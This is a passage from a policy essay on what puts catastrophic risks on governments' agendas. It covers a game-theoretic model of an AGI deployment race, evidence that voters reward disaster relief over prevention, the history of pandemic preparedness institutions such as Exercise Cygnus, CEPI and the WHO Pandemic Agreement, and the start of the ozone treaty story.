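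The Option Space drew its five conditions from cases whose outcomes were already known. It chose well-documented cases that are often mentioned in debates about AI and that led to different amounts of cooperation. Including failures makes the sample better than a collection of success stories. But five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and the post has four main cases, including COVID-19 and the ozone layer, so many other lists of conditions would fit those cases equally well. The Option Space describes the result as "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

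Aligned interests are the hardest condition to judge without knowing the outcome. In April 1986 many observers would have said that Cold War rivals had no shared interest in a treaty. That interest is easy to see in hindsight, because the rivals went on to sign two treaties. Unless someone can measure alignment before the negotiations, this condition means little more than that governments agree when they are willing to.

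Some of the evidence also depends on what counts as success. The Option Space treats the response to SARS as limited because it produced no new treaty, yet the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after SARS, are legally binding on almost every country. A clear cause also can't be strictly necessary for an international agreement, because members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 although they had not settled where COVID-19 came from.

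The main argument for having an institution ready is speed. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, whose staff included both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. The Option Space contrasts the five months that treaty-making took after Chernobyl with the 14 months it took for the Mine Ban Treaty, even though that treaty's supporters used an unusually fast procedure outside the normal forums. A nine-month delay could be decisive if interest fades as quickly as Downs believed.

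Researchers could test the list more fairly by asking people who don't know the outcomes to rate the conditions in cases the post left out, such as the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. Until then, the list is more useful for planning than forecasting. The Option Space found no AI body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing like the IAEA's, and predicted that governments would respond to AI incidents one at a time, with narrow measures.

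### Why a warning might not slow a race

Krueger expects leaders to hold back once they understand that AI could kill them too. David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a mathematical reason to doubt this. In his model, two rivals each decide whether to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can.

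Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying, D the damage from a catastrophe and p the probability that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

Deploy first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − p)D

The expected damage appears in both lines because a catastrophe would hit both sides, whoever caused it. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves pV − I, which doesn't contain D, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between leading and following.

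Suppose V is 100, I is 10 and p is 60%, and a warning shot raises both sides' estimate of the damage from a catastrophe from 200 units to 400.

| | Before the warning (D = 200) | After the warning (D = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −110 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −80 | −160 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 50 | 50 |

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for a situation in which both rivals expect to lose by deploying but would still rather go first. A warning can even speed up the race if each side believes its own system is safer. If each gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe and the rival's a 50% chance, the warning raises the advantage of going first from 70 to 90.

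The result holds only if the winner takes nearly everything, a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, and the warning changes only their estimate of the damage. A real accident would probably also persuade them that failure is more likely, which would lower p and make going first less attractive even in Tan's model. In this example, though, p would have to fall below 10% before following became better.

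The most important assumption is that the rival will certainly deploy if a player waits. If neither side deploys, both get zero, which is better than any outcome in the table. If a player thinks the rival will deploy with probability q, waiting is worth −80q before the warning and −160q after it. Deploying first is better only if q is above 37.5% before the warning, or about 69% after it. So a warning does encourage restraint when players are unsure what their rival will do.

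This also explains why Tan reaches a different conclusion from a 2025 RAND report by Lisa Abraham and colleagues. They modelled rivals who could still choose whether to cooperate, and found that safe development could be stable if the cost of a catastrophe exceeded the advantage of moving first. Tan assumes the race has already started. He thinks reliable monitoring could help by showing each side that the other isn't close to deploying, but that a rival who saw it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

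Tan thinks a shock could still work if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could penalize the first to deploy if its system is unsafe, or make the winner share the gains. In the example before the warning, a penalty above 125 would remove the advantage of going first, as would giving the loser more than about 42% of the prize.

After a catastrophe, there may be no court left to collect ordinary penalties, as Wiener notes. Tan proposes that companies hand over collateral in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. But in a race between countries, someone would still have to enforce the rule on both governments.

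### Who benefits from a shock

One objection to this view is that shocks have often helped people who had proposals ready, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the comet did. Leicht agrees that shocks can build support for good policy if advocates have prepared for them. He recommends investing in ways to find out whether AI contributed to a harm while people still care, and building alliances with groups such as unions and AI ethicists, whose issues may come up first.

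He and the people who think disasters are necessary both accept that a shock can move politics further in a month than years of argument can, and that the opportunity is short. Their claims are also compatible, because governments might need a disaster before they will impose heavy costs on AI companies, and that disaster might still come too late or lead to the wrong law.

They differ over what to do in the meantime. Leicht warned in 2025 that advocates might never get a better opportunity than the one they already had, so saving ambitious proposals for later would be a mistake. By August 2026 he expected a real policy window in 2027, once politicians had seen from the midterm elections how much voters cared about AI. He traced the growing attention to several trends, including cyber risks, election politics and the rapid adoption of AI, but wasn't sure whether they would combine into one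 large issue or fade separately.

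## Whether voters punish politicians for spending on prevention

The view that governments act on AI and other dangers only after a disaster depends partly on the claim that voters reward help afterwards but ignore or punish spending on prevention. If that claim is true, a politician who wants to be re-elected has good reason to wait. But politicians who wait may be misreading voters if voters do value prevention.

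### Votes for relief and for preparedness

The best-known evidence comes from American presidential elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses county results from 1988 to 2004 to test whether the president's party did better where federal disaster spending had risen in the three years before an election. Spending was divided into relief, which was paid after a disaster, for example to compensate farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, which included flood control and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. The analysis adjusts for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous share of the vote.

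Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. The party gained an estimated one vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly negative, and within its margin of error, the party could have lost up to 0.6 points or gained about 0.1 from the same tenfold increase. The data therefore rule out a reward as large as the one for relief, but not a modest punishment.

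Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals, but relief that benefited a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris, brought no detectable gain in votes. Nearly all preparedness spending also pays for things that a community shares, so voters may care more about receiving money themselves than about whether it comes before or after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test this properly because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

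### How much preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. They compared the damage in each county with the preparedness money it had received over the previous two election cycles, and found that 1% more spending went with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 1% more spending, or about $6.7 million, went with about $49.4 million less damage. That is a saving of $7.37 per dollar in one cycle.

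A levee goes on preventing damage after that, but it wears out, and a dollar saved later is worth less than a dollar saved now. The authors assumed 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, which makes each cycle's saving worth about two thirds of the one before:

$5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 + … ≈ $15

The result is rough, since the margin of error on the 0.105% alone would allow anything from about $3 to $27. It is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project it funded would probably save less. But preparedness would be a good investment even at the bottom of that range.

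If the averages held, a president who spent $27 million on disaster relief would gain about 1,000 votes. Spending the same amount on preparedness would gain none, but it would prevent roughly $400 million of damage, much of it after the president had left office. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, as one would expect if politicians respond to this incentive.

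Even a fairly weak political incentive could increase spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra calculate that if the incentive were about an eighth as strong as the one for relief, officials would spend roughly another $1 per person on preparedness. This would total about $291 million and produce a net benefit of about $4 billion.

### Why sensible voters might object to prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters who ignore such a high return myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, use a formal model to show that fully rational voters could behave the same way. As Hartmann (2023) explains in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, the model assumes that voters know what the government spent and whether a disaster happened, but not how likely the disaster was or whether the politician is corrupt. Corrupt politicians in the model profit from prevention projects,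 so they want to spend on them even when there is no need. Spending on prevention therefore makes a politician look less honest.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 politicians are corrupt and always fund prevention, while the 80 honest ones fund it only when it is needed, which is 10% of the time. Then 20 corrupt politicians and 8 honest ones will spend, so a voter who sees an incumbent spending should put the chance of corruption at 20 in 28, or 71%. A randomly chosen challenger has only a 20% chance of being corrupt, so the voter should prefer the challenger. Honest politicians who foresee this will avoid prevention even when it is needed, and corrupt ones may also hold back to keep their jobs. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters know they are getting too little prevention and still re-elect incumbents at very high rates.

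Voters' suspicion of corruption comes from doubt about the danger. If everyone knew that a project was needed, both honest and corrupt politicians would fund it, so voters could not infer corruption from the spending. Prevention spending should therefore look most suspicious when the danger seems unlikely.

Some experimental evidence supports this account. In *Who Do You Trust?* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023), players in a game that simulated a disaster could contribute money to prevent it. Only the leader knew how much prevention cost, and the leader could exaggerate the amount. Players trusted the leader less and gave less when the rules let leaders profit from excess contributions.

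In southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, Hartmann asked people to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament who differed in what they had done about a flood and how well it had worked. Respondents rewarded work on relief more than work on preparedness, but they valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. They also became more willing to reward preparedness after seeing it succeed in earlier rounds. Hartmann found no evidence that worries about corruption explained their low expectations of preparedness.

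### What voters say they want

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters value from how they voted. People show much more support for prevention when researchers ask them directly. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. 69% said the government should prioritise prevention, and 20% said relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

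The survey also described hypothetical governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised disaster spending, which had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. This directly challenges the claim that voters punish prevention, although the hypothetical governors had no opponents calling the spending wasteful.

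The two sets of results could both be right if voters want prevention but can't tell whether they are getting it. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, whereas most voters have probably never heard how much preparedness money their county received. The survey also defined prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which comes close to assuming that it works.

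To check that people meant what they said, Gilens and colleagues looked at state ballot measures on disaster prevention from 1990 to 2022. Voters approved 9 of the 11 legislative referendums (82%), compared with 75% of legislative referendums in general. One fewer approval would have brought the rate down to 73%, so the difference means little, but the results suggest that prevention is not unusually unpopular.

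Some of these votes followed a disaster. In 2006, 64% of Californians backed a $4.1 billion flood control measure, and its supporters cited Hurricane Katrina, which had struck the year before, in their ballot argument. Experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, several months before Katrina. The vote shows that people will pay for prevention after a disaster elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that they would have paid on the experts' warning alone.

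Short told his university that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed (Georgia Tech, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, 2026). The voters in Gailmard and Patty's model object because they can't tell whether the spending is wasteful, so the first condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

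### What legislators think voters want

Legislators may also be misjudging the public. A survey experiment on state legislators and the public found that people were equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*). According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents who saw their own state's figures wanted spending on both to be about six times as high.

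Correcting that belief might not be enough. The legislators also reported responding less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. Even if they misjudge what people want, they may be right about what wins votes. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that relief wins more votes than preparedness, at least while voters hear little about preparedness.

### Experience and information

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. People who said a disaster had affected their household gave no more to preparedness than others, and neither did people in counties with more recorded damage or injuries. This is evidence against the idea that people ignore dangers because no example comes to mind, since those who have lived through a disaster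 have an example.

Information made more difference. Some respondents read that experts thought better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more on average, raising its share from 44% to just under 50%. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. In a second experiment, people were only about half a point more willing, on a ten-point scale, to support a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage when it cost $2 million rather than $14 million.

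The effects were real but small. People who had just read that preparation could have avoided 93% of Katrina's cost still gave half the money to relief. The message also relied on a past disaster. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor likewise found that information about past losses could increase support for preparedness, without difficult predictions about future ones. Campaigners on floods can use such information, but there is none for a danger that has caused no losses.

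### The prevention paradox

When prevention succeeds, no disaster happens, so the money spent on it can look wasted. People often call this the prevention paradox, although epidemiologists also use the phrase for a different idea, that a measure can help a population greatly while doing little for each person in it. Healy and Malhotra, without using the term, explain that voters can't observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations, whereas anyone who receives a relief payment knows roughly what it is worth.

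The problem is less severe when a disaster still happens but does less damage than people expected. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran Project Impact, which gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. Some people credited it with limiting the damage from an earthquake near Seattle in February 2001, which struck on the day the Bush administration cancelled the programme. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share held up 1.9 points better in Project Impact counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint that a visible local programme can win votes, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

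When no disaster happens, voters can learn only from its absence, and how much they learn depends on how common the danger is. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme halves the yearly chance of a disaster and a 50% chance that it does nothing. A four-year term then passes without a disaster.

| | Common danger | Rare danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disaster if the programme does nothing | 50% | 1% |
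| Yearly chance if it works | 25% | 0.5% |
| Chance of four quiet years if it does nothing | 6% | 96% |
| Chance of four quiet years if it works | 32% | 98% |
| Voter's confidence in the programme afterwards | 84% | 50.5% |

Four years without a disaster are good evidence that the programme works against the common danger, but almost no evidence that it works against the rare one, because those years would probably have passed without a disaster anyway. The voter would need about 320 years without a disaster to be as confident about the rare danger as they are about the common one after four.

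Malawi's floods are close to the common case, which may be why Hartmann's respondents could imagine preparedness succeeding and reward it. An unprecedented catastrophe is at least as hard to judge as the rare case, because voters have no past losses to consider and can't observe a reduction in damage. They also have more reason to suspect that a politician is exaggerating the need for prevention. None of these studies tested a danger that had never caused a disaster, but their results give little reason to expect voters to reward politicians for preventing an unprecedented disaster.

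Voters who don't reward prevention don't necessarily punish it either, so elections don't make early action irrational. A politician who cares about a danger for other reasons can probably spend a little on it without losing votes, as George Brown's committee did when it pressed NASA to search for asteroids. Expensive measures are harder, because voters notice higher taxes or lost jobs immediately. President Bush's $7 billion influenza strategy was a larger commitment, but he announced it a year after his last election.

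## What has kept pandemic preparedness on the agenda

President Bush's influenza strategy depended on later governments continuing to fund it, although preparedness wins few votes. Between outbreaks, ministers return to pandemics mostly because of institutional arrangements such as treaty duties, risk registers, exercises and funds. COVID-19 severely tested the arrangements in place by the end of 2019.

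A way of keeping pandemics on the agenda can attract attention without bringing in funding, and funding doesn't always make a country better prepared. For example, a committee may discuss pandemics every year but control no budget, and a government may pay for a stockpile that doesn't suit the next pandemic.

Officials themselves doubted that the arrangements would work. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 officials and other experts who dealt with biotechnology or AI. One senior government adviser said in late 2019 that the world would probably treat pandemics as the United States had treated terrorism before September 11, and would understand the need to prepare only when it was too late. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common such views were, but it helps explain how preparedness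 competes for money.

Most of the devices followed an outbreak.

| Device | Start | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| British national risk assessment | 2005 | Fuel protests, floods and foot-and-mouth disease in 2000 and 2001 |
| International Health Regulations (current version) | Adopted 2005, in force 2007 | SARS, though the revision began in 1995 |
| Joint External Evaluations | 2016 | Ebola in West Africa |
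| CEPI, a vaccine fund | 2017 | Ebola in West Africa |
| Global Health Security Index | 2019 | Ebola, several years earlier |
| Pandemic Fund | 2022 | COVID-19 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Adopted 2025 | COVID-19 |

The British risk assessment is the clearest exception, since no human epidemic led to it. It covers every kind of emergency, so officials can add a danger that has never caused a disaster.

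### The duty to report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are the main binding rules on outbreaks. The previous version required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in 1995 to revise it but made little progress until the SARS outbreak, which Chinese officials at first concealed.

The 2005 version covers any event that might become an international emergency. National officials assess whether the event seriously affects health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, or could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. They must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus and any new type of human influenza. WHO may also learn of an outbreak from news reports or other unofficial sources and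 ask the government to confirm it.

With COVID-19, WHO's freedom to use unofficial sources mattered more than countries' duty to notify it. On December 31, 2019, WHO staff noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia. They asked China for information the next day and received it on January 3, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. WHO declared an international emergency on January 30. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events in 2021, called February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen. The regulations helped get the virus onto WHO's agenda within days, but WHO could not make governments act.

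WHO also cannot punish governments for reporting outbreaks late, and prompt reporting may hurt the country that does it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

The regulations also require every country to maintain laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff, but they set up no fund to pay for this. The original deadline was 2012, but by late 2014 only about a third of countries had told WHO that they complied.

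A health security official told Nathan and Hyams that people naturally concentrate on whatever is in front of them. But an initiative becomes harder to stop once it has staff and resources, which may help explain why governments kept the basic system of the International Health Regulations when they amended them in 2024, after COVID-19. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

### Whether high scores predicted good outcomes

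Until the Ebola epidemic of 2014, governments mostly graded their own compliance with the International Health Regulations. Since 2016 they have been able to invite foreign experts to carry out a Joint External Evaluation, which scores abilities such as laboratory testing from 1 to 5. More than 100 countries had volunteered for one by the time COVID-19 appeared.

The Global Health Security Index assesses countries without an invitation from their governments, using public evidence about their laws, plans, health systems and other matters. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100, with an average of about 40, and found that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

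A ranking that can embarrass governments near the bottom may also reassure those near the top. President Donald Trump cited the index at a White House briefing on February 26, 2020, as evidence that the United States was ready. The United States and Britain went on to have high death rates, while New Zealand, in 35th place with a score of 54, had one of the lowest among rich countries.

Early studies suggested the scores were of little use. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) found that neither the index nor the external evaluations correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. Some comparisons found more recorded deaths in countries with higher scores.

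Such comparisons can mislead, because high-scoring countries tend to be richer, with older populations and better death records. Suppose a virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else, and infects the same share of every age group in two countries. If 20% of people are over 65 in one country and 3% in the other, the older country will have more than four times as many deaths per infection. If the younger country also misses half of its deaths, the older country's official death rate will be almost nine times as high, even if both controlled the virus equally well.

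Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for age and unreported deaths and found that countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality, though the United States remained a striking exception. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) also adjusted for age but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths. Trust was a better predictor, and if the association were causal, raising people's trust in one another to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections by about 40%.

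The index probably measures something useful, since laboratories and trained staff are hard to improvise. But it recorded what a government could do, and the outcome also depended heavily on whether leaders used that capacity early and whether people cooperated.

### Why Britain listed pandemics but was not ready

Pandemic influenza was near the top of Britain's risk assessments for years. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined why this had not led to better preparation. In *Module 1* (2024), its chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

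British officials chose one "reasonable worst-case scenario" to represent each group of risks, then estimated its likelihood and effects. In 2014 and 2016 they left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Only two scenarios concerned new human diseases. One was an influenza pandemic that would kill 750,000 people, a figure they raised to 820,000 in 2019. The other was an emerging infection modelled on SARS, with 200 deaths in the 2019 assessment.

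By June 2023, COVID-19 had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. That is over 1,100 times the toll in the second scenario, but only a little more than a quarter of the toll in the first. The government had therefore imagined a disaster on this scale, but officials assumed that widespread infection would be unavoidable. They planned to cope with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to stopping the spread, so Britain had no system for testing and contact tracing that it could expand quickly.

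Hallett identified other weaknesses in the risk assessments. Officials paid too little attention to people made vulnerable by poor health or poverty, and to how one emergency, or the government's response to it, can cause others. They also failed to link the assessments to a list of the equipment, skills and buildings the country would need.

In several cases, governments listed a risk but did not prepare for it. Between 2008 and 2019, Britain's risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. In its 2018–19 risk register, Northern Ireland's health department warned that inadequate planning might leave the health service unable to respond to an emergency. The department told the Inquiry that it had lacked the resources to do enough about this. The Welsh government's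 main register listed pandemic influenza in 2014, but by 2019 it used the single phrase "disruption event" for all civil emergencies.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the single scenario. She said it wasn't reasonable to plan for everything, and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through several kinds of pandemic. The system was supposed to build general abilities that officials could adapt. She has a fair point, because the missing scenario is easy to spot in an inquiry held after the disaster. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, still considered influenza the largest predictable disease threat.

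But Hallett rejected the claim that a coronavirus pandemic was unforeseeable, because there had been warnings. The SARS-like scenario was based on 2013 advice from an expert committee, which had said it couldn't estimate likelihood or impact beyond an outbreak of that kind. SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus first identified in 2012, had also shown that coronaviruses could pass from animals to people. Britain's 2022 assessment included broader pandemic scenarios.

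### What the exercises changed

An exercise works somewhat like an artificial focusing event. It puts officials through a sudden crisis and reveals how much harm a real one could do. Hallett lists 13 important British exercises between 2003 and 2018. Six concerned influenza, three SARS, two MERS and one Ebola. The choice of subject seems to have depended heavily on the latest outbreak. All three SARS exercises took place in 2003 or 2004, and the first MERS exercise came in 2016, the year after a large outbreak in South Korea. Even so, British officials had rehearsed their response to a coronavirus outbreak five times before COVID-19.

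The scenario for Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, began with three MERS patients and ended with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing on the South Korean response, a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation, and a test that laboratories could scale up. The Department of Health, which had commissioned the exercise, never assigned the actions to anyone. It completed some of them in part, but not the briefing or the quarantine plan. In September 2020 it acknowledged that understanding the Asian response sooner might have helped it build testing systems earlier.

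South Korea had learned the same lessons from the real outbreak. It responded by building up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories, which helped it find and isolate COVID-19 cases quickly in January 2020. The London exercise, which simulated the same disease, did not change Britain's readiness. A real outbreak probably made it easier to fund laboratories, though South Korea also differed from Britain in other ways.

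Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people took part over three days. The scenario was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The official report found British preparedness "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals and social care lacked the capacity to expand, and organisations had made plans without consulting one another.

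Cygnus gained the government's attention. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, told a committee of ministers that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. Officials also began drafting emergency legislation, which later became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in 2021 that the government had fully dealt with only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus by June 2020. Planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which had a political deadline, had displaced pandemic work and taken up 56 of the emergency secretariat's 94 staff.

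Secrecy made the lessons easier to neglect. Peters reports in the magazine *The MJ* that the Inquiry heard the government had kept them from local authorities. The public couldn't read the report until *The Guardian* published a leaked copy in May 2020, and the government published it that October. Cygnus therefore did not meet Birkland's condition that the public and policymakers learn of an event at about the same time. Before COVID-19, no campaign group or opposition party could ask what had happened to the 22 lessons.

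The United States held a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. Officials from federal agencies and 12 states responded to an imaginary influenza virus from China that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. They were unsure which agency was in charge, had too little money to respond, and couldn't quickly obtain enough masks and other supplies. A draft report circulated inside the government that October, about three months before doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. That was too little time to judge fairly whether the exercise could have improved readiness, whereas Britain had more than three years to act on Cygnus.

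Several of Hallett's ten recommendations would add deadlines and publicity to arrangements that Britain already had. She proposed a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six. Governments would also report to their legislatures on preparedness every three years, and an independent statutory body would advise the governments. The UK government has since created a single Cabinet committee for resilience, opened its risk assessment to more outside challenge and designed a national programme of exercises. It held a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

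### Offices and funds

American pandemic offices have repeatedly opened after an outbreak and shrunk when attention moved on. President Barack Obama's staff set up a White House unit for global health security after the Ebola outbreak, and President Trump's staff merged it into other units in 2018. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law, which made the office harder to abolish but left its staffing to the president. By mid-2025, in Trump's second term, it had almost no staff.

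Funding was also vulnerable. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects belonged to the vaccine and drug agency that Congress had created in the 2006 preparedness law. The agency had survived for almost twenty years, but that didn't protect its programmes from a health secretary who distrusted the technology.

Preparedness is hard to describe in a budget, which is part of the difficulty. One official told Nathan and Hyams that when a health ministry asks for preparedness money, the treasury wants to know exactly what the money will buy and what return to expect. Finance ministries have no standard definition of preparedness. Another interviewee said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unpredictable event outside the normal budget.

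A standing fund avoids some of this by collecting money before anyone needs it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations launched in 2017, funds vaccines against diseases that offer companies little profit. When the Ebola epidemic began, promising vaccines had existed for years, but no one had paid for large trials. CEPI was already supporting work on MERS vaccines, including one at Oxford University, when COVID-19 appeared. On January 23, 2020, a week before WHO declared an emergency, CEPI announced grants for three COVID-19 vaccine projects, one of them at Moderna. Governments later provided much larger sums, and these vaccines also relied on decades of earlier research. Still, CEPI is the best example here of a device that improved readiness, because it had money, staff and partners in place before the outbreak.

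The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, also set up in 2017 in response to Ebola, did much worse. It sold bonds to investors, who would lose money to fund aid for poor countries if an outbreak met conditions that included a 12-week wait and thresholds for deaths and spread. The facility released about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, when the virus had already reached nearly every country. The World Bank later let the facility close.

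Its successor, the Pandemic Fund, makes grants between outbreaks for laboratories, surveillance and staff. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed at least $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding. In roughly its first two years, the fund awarded $885 million, about 4% of the estimated need for that period. CEPI has also fallen short of its funding targets. It sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, but a donors' conference in March 2022, while COVID-19 was still spreading, raised about $1.5 billion.

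### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

On May 20, 2025, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty meant to help countries prevent pandemics and share vaccines more fairly. They reached agreement partly by postponing the most disputed subject, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Countries can't begin considering ratification until they adopt the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*, and the treaty then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

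The dispute is mainly between richer and poorer countries. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains that richer governments want scientists to have fast, open access to data on new pathogens. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly. Richer countries then bought most of the early doses, so poorer countries want a guarantee that anyone who shares a sample will receive the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests.

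Rich countries have agreed in principle that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO. Some poorer countries want to enforce such promises through a database of virus genes open only to users who have signed a contract. Scientists object that this would slow research, because they need to compare a virus's genes with data held elsewhere, such as data on human proteins. James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, suggests leaving the data open and requiring a contract only when a company wants to sell a product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network answers that by then the company would already have the data it needed and could refuse to sign.

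Negotiators were supposed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026, but on May 1 WHO (2026) announced that they needed longer. In September they were still discussing basic matters, such as which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush. Another round ended on November 13 without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) now gives May 2027 as the target.

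The negotiations have kept pandemics on WHO's agenda for years after public interest faded, but they have not yet bound anyone to share samples or vaccines. The delay is also giving governments time to make other arrangements. The United States, which has left WHO and takes no part in the talks, is offering individual countries health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told KBIA that these deals could undermine the shared system before negotiators finish it. A country that has already promised its data to the United States would have less to bargain with in the WHO talks.

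## What put ozone loss and climate change on the agenda and kept them there

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, after only nine months of formal talks, from December 1986 to September 1987. They signed it before anyone had proved that those chemicals were causing the ozone losses scientists had measured. Some people cite the treaty as evidence that governments need a shock to act, and others as evidence that a warning can be enough. The dates give some support to both views.

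Ozone is a form of oxygen. Most of it lies more than 10 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, of the University of Michigan, worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but hardly any chlorine seemed to reach that height. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, found a source. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, do not break down near the ground. They drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, which then react in a cycle:

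Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs last for more than a century, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

| Date | Decision or discovery | Evidence of ozone loss at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | Theory only |
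| 1978 | United States bans most CFC spray cans | Theory only |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, without limits | Little published evidence |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole | Large loss over Antarctica, cause unproven |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Cause still disputed |
| March 1988 | International scientific review | Losses over populated regions too, and CFCs blamed for the hole |
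| June 1990 | Governments agree to end most production by 2000 | Strong |

### What the 1974 warning achieved

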